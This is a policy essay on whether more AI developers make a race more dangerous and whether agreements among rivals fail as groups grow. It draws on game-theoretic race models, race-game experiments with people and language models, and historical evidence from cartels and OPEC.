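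Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, both from 2013, complicate that explanation. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 percent but cut its accidents by roughly two thirds. The industry association was the same size in both studies and its sanctions were equally weak, so neither size nor sanctions can explain why pollution rose while accidents fell. One possible reason is that an explosion makes the news and damages the whole industry, while most people never hear about routine emissions at a single plant. Accidents also destroy a company's own equipment, so it has a reason to prevent them even if it cares nothing about its peers.

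Rees's title refers to this shared exposure. After Three Mile Island, the utilities believed that another serious accident anywhere could end nuclear power in the United States, so each had a strong interest in how the worst plant was run. With that interest, and a regulator behind them, several dozen companies accepted inspections that most industries would resist, and their number did not prevent this. The comparison with the chemical programme can't show that a larger group does no harm, because that programme was both larger and weaker, and two cases can't separate the effects of size and weakness.

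There are fewer AI developers than members of either body, and they may share some of the utilities' exposure, since a catastrophe at one company could bring severe restrictions on all. But they lack the outside backing, and Austin doubts that SAFA will ever have a regulator behind it. Developers also compete for customers. In INPO's early years, most utilities sold electricity in their own territories, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers to one another, and they could usually recover the cost of safety through regulated prices. An AI developer that takes six weeks to run extra tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, and its rivals may gain when it reports an accident.

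## Does each additional developer make the race more dangerous?

Competition makes it hard for AI developers to police themselves, and it may intensify as more of them join the race. If each new rival makes the others less careful, ten developers need an agreement more urgently than three do, and a merger could achieve some of what an agreement would. Most formal models of the race support this idea, but the result depends on what a new developer brings and how much the developers know about one another.

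### The original model

The claim goes back at least to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), which models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The *enmity* between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

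Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If one of N teams cuts its safety level, s, by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth es more to it than letting a rival win. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in N. The team stops cutting when es/µ equals 1/N, so it chooses s = µ/(eN). The probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(eN), provided µ is smaller than eN. With µ and e both equal to 1, that is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 83 percent for six.

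Extra teams don't always add danger. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. When e is 0.5 and µ is 5, capability matters far more than skimping on safety, and going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3.0 to 1.3 percent. If µ is 1 instead, the same change raises it from 56 to 72 percent.

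Frontier developers can study one another's released models, so their situation is probably closer to a third version, in which every team knows every team's capability and an additional team always raises the risk. But in all of these versions only the winner can cause a disaster, so none of them accounts for an accident at a company in third place.

### Dividing the same resources among more firms

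In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

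The model also has a critical number of firms. Below it, a firm that builds AGI can expect to gain, even allowing for the chance of catastrophe. Above it, even the firm that builds AGI can expect to lose, but the firms still race.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it goes well and nothing to the losers, while a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm. If the probability of catastrophe is 30 percent, winning has an expected value of 40 (70 minus 30). If more competition raises that probability to 60 percent, the expected value of winning falls to −20. But a firm that drops out and lets a rival win has an expected value of −60, because the catastrophe would still affect it. No firm gains by dropping out, even though every firm would prefer that nobody build AGI.

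Dziuda made a similar point in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), saying that because other firms are racing, each "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Firms in this position would welcome a rule that bound them all. That could explain why some executives ask for regulation while spending billions on development, though a wish to hold back competitors would also explain it.

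The effect of a government limit on computing power also depends on the critical number. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, extra resources also make it safer, because the firms spend some of them on safety, but when there are many, they make it more dangerous. A limit on chips could therefore delay AGI in an industry with few firms but make it riskier when it came. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Six real developers could be above or below the critical number, depending on how likely a catastrophe is and how much they value winning, and nobody has measured either.

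The assumption of a fixed pool of resources is reasonable for a merger, because the merged company would own both companies' chips. It is reasonable for the entry of a new developer only if chips are so scarce that the others must do without whatever the entrant buys.

### Adding developers with their own computing power

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan assumes that each developer has its own computing power, so a newcomer reduces the others' chances of winning but not their computing power. Each developer chooses what share of that power to devote to capability research during a "takeoff", the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up.

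Gan measures danger as *cumulative hazard*, the sum of the risks in each month. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. A developer decides whether to take one more month in three steps:

1. If every developer took the extra month, cumulative hazard would fall by an amount V. Each of N equal developers causes only one Nth of the hazard, so a developer that waits alone reduces it by V/N.
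2. Waiting costs the developer r, the monthly discount rate, because its profits come later. It also costs κ(N − 1)π/N in lost chances of winning the commercial prize. Here κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain.
3. The developer waits if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

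The right-hand side is the *hurdle*, the amount of safety a month of waiting must add before a racing developer will wait. Under a common rule, all the developers wait together, so nobody's odds of winning change. The rule is also based on the whole reduction in hazard instead of one Nth of it, so its hurdle is only r.

Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month and κ at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. The prize is worth three times the rest of one developer's business, so π is 3/(3 + N). With three developers, π is 0.5 and the hurdle is 3 × 0.25 plus 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent a month.

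| Developers | Nr | κ(N − 1)π | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, racing | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3, racing | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4, racing | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Any number, under a common rule | – | – | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

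Each developer after the second adds less risk than the one before. A single developer would have nobody to race, so the risk would be 6 percent, the same as under the common rule. The second developer adds 47 percentage points, the third 22 and the fourth 6. A fifth adds nothing, because four developers already spend all they can on research (the model reserves 5 percent for safety). If two of three developers merged, the risk would fall from 75 to 53 percent, still about nine times the risk under a common rule.

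Reducing the value of a head start could lower the risk as much as a merger would. If a head start were worth half as much, perhaps because customers could easily switch to a later model, the risk with three developers would be 49 percent.

These numbers are illustrative, and the 75 percent risk at full speed is an assumption. Gan took it and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and chose κ so that three racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, and the gap shrinks from 69 points to 21. If it is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes three developers behave as assumed. The common rule's 0.06 percent is also close to a complete halt in capability research for almost six years, far beyond anything developers have proposed. It looks attractive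 partly because the model leaves out what developers earn from customers during the takeoff.

Gan also describes an industry in which the number of developers wouldn't matter. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace set by the common rule even if that rule didn't exist. In practice, developers would publish some findings late and keep others private, and foreign rivals could use whatever was published.

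### Why a crowded race may be a slower one

The table's results depend on Gan's choice to hold the industry's total hazard constant at a given research share, so that three developers working at the same pace are no more dangerous together than two. This isolates the effect of competition, but it also means that each developer causes a smaller part of the danger as the group grows, and so has less reason to be careful.

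If each developer instead adds the same hazard regardless of how many others there are, Gan's formula gives hurdles of about 7.5 percent a month for two developers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Beyond three, each developer becomes slightly more willing to wait, because a month's head start improves a developer's chances less when it has nine rivals than when it has two. Total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for up to five developers, because the hazard from another developer outweighs the reduction from each one moving more slowly.

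Polborn, one of the three economists behind the model with a fixed pool of resources, had earlier reached a stronger conclusion. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) argues that two is the worst number of competitors and that adding more reduces recklessness. In this model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any developer passes an unknown danger point, a catastrophe hits them all.

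A catastrophe is equally bad for a developer whether it has one rival or nine, but the benefit of loosening restrictions slightly shrinks as rivals are added, because a small advantage is less likely to beat all of them. With two or more developers, no developer gains by being stricter than its loosest rival, since that rival already determines the risk, so they all end up with the same restrictions.

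In Polborn's numerical example, risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. The probability of catastrophe in the safest stable outcome is then (N − 1)αv / [(N − 1)αv + N(N + v)], where N is the number of developers, v is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how strongly the contest favours the most powerful technology. If v is 0.1 and α is 3, so that a technology twice as powerful has eight times the odds of winning, the risk falls from 6.7 percent with two developers to 6.1 percent with three and about 4 percent with six. If α is 30, the risk with two developers is 42 percent, so extreme competition can make developers reckless even when they value winning at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe.

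Three features limit how far this result goes:

- The developer most eager to win sets the restrictions for everyone. If a third developer joins that values winning twice as much as the first two (v = 0.2), the risk rises from 6.7 to 11 percent.
- All the developers share one danger point, so a newcomer with the same restrictions adds no new way for things to go wrong. If accidents were independent, six developers with a 4 percent risk each would together run a 22 percent risk, compared with 13 percent for two developers at 6.7 percent each.
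- Complete recklessness is always stable too. If everyone else has dropped all restrictions, a developer that keeps its own loses the contest and prevents nothing.

Adding a careful developer may therefore be harmless or even helpful, while adding a reckless one is dangerous in almost any model. The danger from an actual entrant probably depends more on its attitude to risk and the quality of its safety work than on how many developers are already in the race.

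### When one developer slows down

A company that wants less danger can slow down and hope its rivals follow. Gan calculates what would happen if one of three developers cut its research to the common rule's level. The other two would reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve if it bound all three. A milder cut by one developer would achieve about the same share of the reduction possible if all three made it. If one developer cut its research to 10 percent, the risk would fall to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three did so.

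Cutting the risk by eighteen percentage points is a large benefit from one company's decision, if the starting risk is anywhere near 75 percent. But the company would give up most of its chance of winning to its rivals.

Rivals might not follow a smaller slowdown. Gan finds that when developers are nearly level and one slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the rest of a developer's business. With two developers, any prize is large enough. The prize must be worth more than 3 times the rest of the business with three developers, 8 times with four, and 24 times with six. Below that level, the rivals speed up, because a competitor's slowdown gives a developer more to gain from speeding up if its odds were poor, and less if they were already good.

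Gan assumes a prize worth exactly 3 times the rest of the business. At that size, a small slowdown by one developer would make its rivals slow down if there is only one, have no effect if there are two, and make them speed up if there are three. This is the strongest theoretical reason to think that leading by example gets harder as the group grows. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have a more optimistic model, in which competitors should also slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to moving cautiously, and all of the firms may end up better off.

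Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord, which requires audits but sets no speed limit. The Accord does not change the hurdle, because each developer still gains as much from arriving early. But audits could lead developers to do more safety work. If each of three developers spent 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, about as much as if one of the three had left the race. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, the risk would be 4 percent.

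Part of the benefit disappears because safer developers race harder. In this scenario they raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves no computing power for customers. Real companies need customers to pay for their chips, so the model probably exaggerates this reaction. Gan finds a similar effect if audits make safety research more productive. Faster racing then cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

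### Two developers can race or hold back

Even with only two developers, the outcome isn't fixed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed. Only when the more advanced firm goes beyond what that knowledge can handle do both firms face a risk of disaster, which would end their profits permanently.

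Suppose safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and racing raises a firm's own profits by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. Profits then grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and by 5 percent if both keep pace with safety. If the risk of disaster is also the same whenever the leader is beyond the safe level, the two cutoffs that Fudenberg and Koh derive are 5 and 10 percent a year.

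| Yearly risk of disaster while racing | What the firms do |
| --- | --- |
| Below 5 percent | Race; they can't sustain permanent pacing |
| 5 to 10 percent | Either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10 percent | Pace; racing regardless of the rival no longer pays |

When the risk is below 5 percent, both firms earn more by racing, because 5 percent of extra growth outweighs the danger to their profits. An agreement to slow down would make both poorer, so from their point of view racing isn't a failure to cooperate. The public might still want them to slow down, because a disaster could harm other people far more than it harmed the firms.

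The middle range is a stag hunt. Above 10 percent, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because it gives up 10 percent of growth a year (half of 20) but avoids a larger risk until the rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress and more patient firms also make pacing easier.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that rivals see a firm's internal progress only when it deploys a model, after a fixed delay. A firm could sprint during the delay and keep its lead even after its rival noticed and began racing too. When the risk is moderate, pacing therefore survives only if the delay is short enough.

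The longest delay at which pacing can hold depends heavily on the yearly risk of disaster. With the same growth rates and a discount rate of 12 percent, their formula gives a limit of about three months at a risk of 5.1 percent, about a year and a half at 5.5 percent, and about three years at 6 percent. Below 5 percent, even complete openness wouldn't be enough, and above 10 percent, pacing can hold however long the delay. Outside evaluators who can see unreleased models, as METR has begun to do, would shorten the actual delay, which would matter most to firms just above the 5 percent cutoff.

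This result in favour of openness conflicts with the original model, in which Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. With two teams and µ and e both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows any capabilities and 67 percent if both know all of them. But teams in that model choose a level of safety once and can't react to what the others do, so knowing that a rival is close behind only gives them a reason to cut corners. Developers who can respond can also use that knowledge to punish a rival that races ahead, much as firms in a price-fixing ring can punish a member that cuts its prices. Real developers release models every few months and adjust constantly, so the result in favour of openness seems more relevant to them.

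Economists also disagree about whether fear of a catastrophe can slow a race at all. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the risk of catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and so cancels out of each one's decision about when to deploy, which means that even an enormous catastrophe would deter nobody. Fudenberg and Koh probably reach a different result because a leader in their model can reduce the danger by pausing. If five other developers were right behind it, a pause would achieve much less, and the pessimistic result would be closer to the truth. They analysed only two firms, so we can't tell from their model how quickly pacing breaks down as others join.

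### People and language models in a race

Experiments could show whether real players behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people and had each choose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Against a safe rival, Unsafe also earned 2.4 points immediately, compared with 1 point for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

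Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points but could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

Fernández Domingos and Han had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher. They found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent versions, and people's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. For someone who was level with the rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. People who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more than people who were ahead, but this was statistically significant in only one of the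 two main versions of the analysis (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113).

The response to a rival's last move fits the idea that restraint and recklessness both spread. That kind of reaction would also help a developer that slowed down first. But the researchers found it only after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm it. A setback in the game also hurt only the winner, so there was no shared catastrophe. And every race had two players, so the experiment can't show what a third would do.

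In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) varied the number of players, using language models instead of people. They first had seven models play the same game in pairs. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often, at 17 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite most often, at 83 percent. Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 percent of the time, while people had chosen it 56 percent of the time.

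Pham and colleagues then ran 180 races with three, four or five players, which produced 6,120 decisions. Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed from model to model. GPT-5-nano behaved somewhat like the people who feared falling behind, choosing Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time wherever it stood. When the researchers told GPT-5-nano that it was playing a company executive who liked risk, it instead took more risks in the lead than in last place.

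The number of rivals may still matter, because any effect it had was mixed up with the effect of lower payoffs. The players in each race shared a fixed benefit of 4 points a round, and each lost 1 point by playing Safe. If everyone played Safe, each player therefore gained a net 1 point with two players, gained nothing with four, and lost 0.2 with five.

The models may not have understood the game well, either. When Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time. They describe their findings as exploratory, and small models playing for points are a poor guide to what the boards of AI companies would do.

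### What would settle the question

The models differ on how rivals react when one developer slows down, and outsiders could observe that reaction. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down too if the developer's commitment is credible. Gan expects the reaction to a small slowdown to weaken as the number of rivals grows, and eventually to reverse. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, rivals might match the slowdown or ignore it, depending on what they already expected.

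Anthropic's decision to delay a training run by at least six weeks is a weak first test. OpenAI had already promised to slow down, so a change in its pace might have nothing to do with the delay. The effect would probably also be too small to measure. In Gan's model, even a near-total halt by one of three developers lowers the others' research share by only 15 percentage points. Logs of computing power like those Dean and Larsen proposed could detect a change of that size despite an error of 6 percent, but almost certainly not the reaction to a six-week delay.

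A better test would use several longer slowdowns at different times. Developers that had agreed to some pacing could take turns, in random order, delaying a training run by three months, while an evaluator recorded how the others divided their computing power before and after each delay. Sales data could help estimate κ by showing how many customers a company wins, and keeps, when it releases a better model a month before its rivals. If customers soon return to those rivals, the prize for speed is smaller than Gan assumed, and an additional developer adds less danger.

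Experimenters could test the effect of group size much more cheaply by randomly assigning people to races with two, three, four or six players. Each player's pay for safe choices would be the same in every group, and a catastrophe would wipe out everyone's earnings. The total risk of catastrophe wouldn't depend on the number of players in half the groups, while each player would add a separate risk in the other half. If people in larger groups took more chances in both halves, competition would be the likely cause. If they played no less safely but suffered more catastrophes when each player added a risk, the extra danger would come from the number of separate risks.

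## Do agreements between rivals fail as their number grows?

The AI race is too young to show how many developers can keep an agreement, but price fixing has a much longer history. A *cartel* is a group of rivals that agree to charge more, or produce less, than they would if they competed. Each member can then profit by secretly undercutting the rest. Economists have long expected small groups to keep such agreements more easily. Theory and experiments in which the players can't talk support this, but the record of real cartels is much less clear.

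### How much the future has to matter

A firm keeps to a price agreement if the profits it expects later are worth more to it than one large gain from cheating. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, derive the standard condition for n equal firms that together earn a profit of M in each period:

1. A firm that keeps the agreement earns M/n in every period. If it values profit in the next period at a fraction δ of profit now, the whole stream is worth M/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …), or M/(n(1 − δ)).
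2. A firm that charges slightly less than the others takes every customer and earns almost M, once. The others then cut their prices to cost for good, so the cheat earns nothing afterwards.
3. Keeping the agreement pays if M/(n(1 − δ)) is at least M, which means that δ must be at least 1 − 1/n.

The required weight on the future is 0.50 for two firms, 0.67 for three, 0.83 for six and 0.90 for ten. It rises because each firm's share of the agreed profit shrinks as the group grows, while a firm that cheats still takes the whole market.

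A period here is the time a firm can profit from cheating before its rivals respond. Suppose each firm values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. The table shows the largest group that could keep an agreement if the market is certain to continue, and if it has a 30 percent chance of ending each year.

| Time before rivals respond | Largest group, market certain to continue | Largest group, 30 percent chance a year of ending |
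| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 114 | 26 |
| 3 months | 38 | 9 |
| 1 year | 10 | 2 |
| 2 years | 5 | None |

Speed of detection matters more than a few extra members. In a market that might soon end, ten firms that respond to cheating within a month can keep an agreement, while two firms that need two years can't. AI developers may be closer to this kind of market, because a company that expects the race to be won within a few years has less future cooperation to lose by cheating.

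Meeting the condition means that no firm would gain by breaking an agreement. It doesn't guarantee that firms will reach one, because a market in which they all charge the lowest possible price is also stable.

### Spotting a cheat among many

George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that secret price cuts are the main threat to a cartel, and that they are harder to detect when there are many sellers. A firm often sees only its own sales, so when customers leave, it has to work out whether a rival has secretly cut prices or whether it lost them by chance.

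Suppose a market has 1,200 customers, and one firm cheats and takes 60 of them, in equal numbers from each rival. With two firms, the only victim loses 60 of its 600 customers. Random turnover would cause a loss that large less than 1 percent of the time, so the victim has good reason to suspect cheating. With six firms, each of the five victims loses 12 of its 200 customers, and random turnover would cause a loss that large about 20 percent of the time.

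If the five victims added up their figures, they would find a combined loss of 60 out of 1,000 customers, which would happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time. Sharing information therefore removes much of the disadvantage of a large group.

Firms that can't tell cheating from bad luck may have to retaliate in either case. In a 1984 model by Edward Green and Robert Porter, an unexpected fall in demand can set off a price war even if nobody has cheated, because a cartel that ignored possible signs of cheating would encourage it. The equivalent for AI developers would be resuming development at full speed because of a false alarm.

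### Two firms, four firms and the chance to talk

In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler compared experimental markets of two, three, four and five firms, keeping everything else the same. The firms could not communicate. Participants chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. Some pairs held their output down. Groups of three produced about as much as theory predicts for firms that each seek only their own profit in that round, and groups of four or five produced that much or more.

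Practice doesn't seem to change this. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran similar markets for 1,200 periods, long enough for pairs to learn to collude, but none of their groups of four became permanently collusive. The effect of group size may be weaker among managers. According to a summary in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, one experiment found more collusion between two firms than among three when firms did not communicate, but the difference was not statistically significant in its sample of managers.

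Real executives can usually talk, legally or not, so Fonseca and Normann also varied whether firms could communicate. Their 168 students played firms in markets of two, four, six or eight, with six markets of each size. In every round each firm chose a price from 0 to 100, and the one with the lowest price sold to all 300 customers. The students could not communicate for the first 29 rounds. In the next 24 they could exchange typed messages for a minute before choosing a price, but their promises were not binding.

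| Firms | Average price without talking | Average price with talking | Increase | Rounds at 99 or 100 with talking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43 | 75% |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75 | 77% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 63 | 53% |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54 | 36% |

Prices rose in all 24 markets once the students could talk. Larger groups still did worse, but groups of eight firms that talked charged slightly more than pairs that didn't. The standard condition predicts these results badly. After the twentieth round of each part, each round had a five in six chance of being followed by another. If firms weighted future profits by that chance, six firms could just have sustained the highest price and eight could not. But prices fell almost to zero in groups of four and six that didn't talk, and stayed above half of the maximum in groups of eight that did.

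Part of the larger groups' success was temporary. In the last five rounds, average prices were 91, 63, 59 and 39, from the smallest groups to the largest. Groups also had trouble restoring their price after it dropped. With eight firms, 95 percent of prices below 99 were followed by another price below 99.

Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, ran a version in which two, four or six firms chose quantities instead of prices. Once the firms could talk, their number had no significant effect on the outcome. The two experiments' results differ on whether talking removes the effect of group size or only shrinks it, but in both, being unable to talk hurts larger groups most.

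The kind of talk also matters. *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* compared free written messages with public announcements of prices that firms need not honour. Announcements helped firms collude only when there were two of them and they were alike. The posts in which Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed pacing resemble announcements more than negotiations, so this finding gives little reason to expect much from them. Regular private meetings might achieve more, but antitrust law makes them riskier. In Fonseca and Normann's markets, groups of four had the most to lose from a ban on talking, followed by groups of six, which is about the number of American frontier developers.

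The effect of talking may last after the talking stops. Six other groups of four could talk in the first part but not in the second. They still averaged 67 in the second part, compared with 6 for groups that had never talked. Groups that played both parts in silence did no better than the others, so experience alone doesn't explain the difference. With only six groups, though, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

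### How long real cartels last

Many cartels last longer than we would expect if cheating were as hard to prevent as Stigler thought. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reports average durations of between 3.7 and 10 years in the studies it reviews. Many cartels broke up within a year, but others lasted for decades, and the De Beers diamond cartel went about a hundred years before its first breakdown.

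Levenstein and Suslow also collected detailed histories of 19 industries. A selection of them shows how little the number of members reveals by itself.

| Cartel | Members | Average length of an agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rayon | 2 | 8 years |
| Railroads in the US Midwest | 3–4 | 1.7 years |
| Cement | 4 | 40 years |
| Bromine | 7–15 | 6 years |
| Beer in Sweden | 23–193 | 29 years |
| Tea | 349 | 3.5 years |
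| Beer in the United States | 550–780 | 9 years |

Two groups of about four firms are at opposite extremes. The Swedish brewers' early agreements failed because nobody could check whether members complied, but in 1906, with a stronger trade association, they started one that lasted fifty years. The American brewers' agreement lasted nine years, but a price war broke out in every one of them.

Studies with larger samples disagree about whether cartels with more members fail sooner. Richard Posner's 1970 study of American cases found that 52 percent of the 79 cartels with up to ten members lasted at least six years, compared with 64 percent of the 28 larger ones. With so few cartels, the gap could easily be due to chance. Another American study also found that cartels with more firms lasted longer, while others found no clear effect or found that they ended sooner.

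How long an agreement lasts seems to depend more on its members' combined market share than on their number. Three studies found that cartels lasted longer when their members had a larger share of the market. This suggests that an agreement among six AI companies that covers nearly all frontier development would last longer than one among three that leaves out strong rivals.

Cheating also destroyed fewer of these cartels than theory suggests. Across the 19 industries, it ended only three of the 50 agreements. The arrival of new competitors ended just over a third, disputes over dividing profits or adjusting terms about a quarter, war 15 percent, and legal action a little over 10 percent. In other studies, internal conflict accounts for between a quarter and three fifths of breakdowns, partly because those studies count cheating and disagreement together.

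An AI agreement would be exposed to both main causes of cartel failure, new entrants and disputes over terms. A slowdown gives followers time to reach the frontier, much as a cartel's high prices attract new producers. Disputes are also likely because the industry changes within months, so a limit that seemed fair in January may favour one company by June. Levenstein and Suslow report that unstable demand tends to shorten the life of cartels, and that one British study found collusion less common in fast-growing industries than in those with moderate growth.

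### Why some large cartels hold together

The larger cartels usually had help organising. Among the international cartels that authorities prosecuted in the 1990s, a trade association or a government played a central part in organising every one with more than about six firms. In several samples of American cases, trade associations took part in 23 to 44 percent of the conspiracies, mainly those with many members.

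These organisations collected the information that individual firms lacked. Several European cartels sent their figures on orders, production and sales to Fides, a Swiss company that added them up and returned the totals. The American sugar refiners' association heard accusations of cheating and let the accused firm prove its innocence. Some cartels went further and sold all their goods through a joint agency, so members had no prices of their own to cut.

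In a citric acid cartel of the 1990s, senior executives settled the broad terms, and lower-level managers exchanged sales figures every month. At the end of the year, a company that had sold more than its quota had to buy citric acid from one that had sold less. Members therefore gained very little by exceeding their quotas, and nobody had to start a price war to punish those who did.

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010), a later study of 81 convicted international cartels, tested whether such arrangements worked. About a third of the cartels compensated members whose sales fell short of their allocation, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that relied on trade associations were less likely to collapse from internal causes or new competition. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse, but retaliation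 may not have caused the collapses, since members have most reason to retaliate when an agreement is already failing.

The same doubt affects the evidence on compensation, because cartels choose their own rules. Zhou studied 135 cartels discovered by the European Commission and initially found no significant link between how long they lasted and whether they used information exchange with transfers. After correcting for which cartels chose these methods, Zhou found results consistent with the methods helping cartels last longer. Perhaps the cartels that most need these methods are the most likely to adopt them.

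This evidence is relevant to SAFA, the planned standards body, which could collect reports from developers much as a trade association does. Levenstein and Suslow add that where the law restricts trade associations, cartels succeed mainly in industries with few firms. If antitrust law limited SAFA to handling test methods and incident reports, the number of developers would probably matter more for limits on the pace of development.

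### OPEC, which outlasts its own quotas

An agreement can last a long time and have little effect. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) was founded in 1960 and has set formal production quotas since 1982. Its members must vote unanimously to change output, according to CNN's *OPEC Fast Facts* (2026). OPEC now has eleven members.

OPEC's members vote for production limits much more reliably than they keep them. The political scientist Jeff Colgan calculated that members exceeded their quotas 96 percent of the time (*OPEC the phantom menace*, Good Authority). Countries didn't cut production or slow its growth when they joined, and changes in quotas usually didn't change how much they produced. Colgan concluded in his 2014 paper *The Emperor Has No Clothes* that OPEC has little or no effect on its members' production.

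That conclusion may be too strong. Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that failing to find a statistically significant effect doesn't show that there isn't one. The 96 percent figure also measures how often members exceeded their quotas, but not by how much. A country that went 2 percent over its quota might have gone 20 percent over that level without one.

Even loose quotas can drive members away. Angola left in 2024 after a dispute over its quota, according to Gulf News' *What is OPEC, OPEC+?* The United Arab Emirates left this year, frustrated with the production caps, according to The Straits Times' *US pushed Venezuela, Iraq to consider leaving OPEC, sources say* (2026). Qatar and Ecuador had already left, in 2019 and 2020. The Straits Times also reports that the Trump administration encouraged Venezuela and Iraq to leave because it wanted them to produce more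 oil. Both are still members.

We can't infer from OPEC how eleven companies would behave. Levenstein and Suslow left state-run cartels out of their survey because governments also want stability and political influence, and have other ways to enforce a deal. But OPEC's record does show that duration is a poor measure of success. A safety agreement that lasted sixty years while its members exceeded their limits 96 percent of the time could be worse than none if the public relied on it.

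### The cartels nobody caught

Most of what economists know about recent cartels comes from those that authorities caught. Cartels that kept good records, had many members or used a trade association may have been easier to catch, and authorities may never have discovered some that ran smoothly among three firms. The official dates of the known cartels are also uncertain, because prosecutors and companies often negotiate them in plea bargains.

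Samples of cartels are also biased towards firms that gain more from talking. In Fonseca and Normann's experiment, talking raised the price by 43 points for pairs and by 54 to 75 for larger groups. If firms expected a fine equivalent to 50 points, the average pair would not risk talking, because it could already charge 50 without it and would gain less than the fine. Investigators would then find many cartels with four to eight members and few with two, although pairs find collusion easiest. Causation can also run from prices to the number of firms, because high prices keep weak firms in business.

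Illegality also changes how cartels work. Members can't sign an enforceable contract, openly hire an independent auditor or ask a court to settle a dispute. Developers could do some of these things if the law allowed their agreement, so they may be better able to keep one than the record of illegal cartels suggests.
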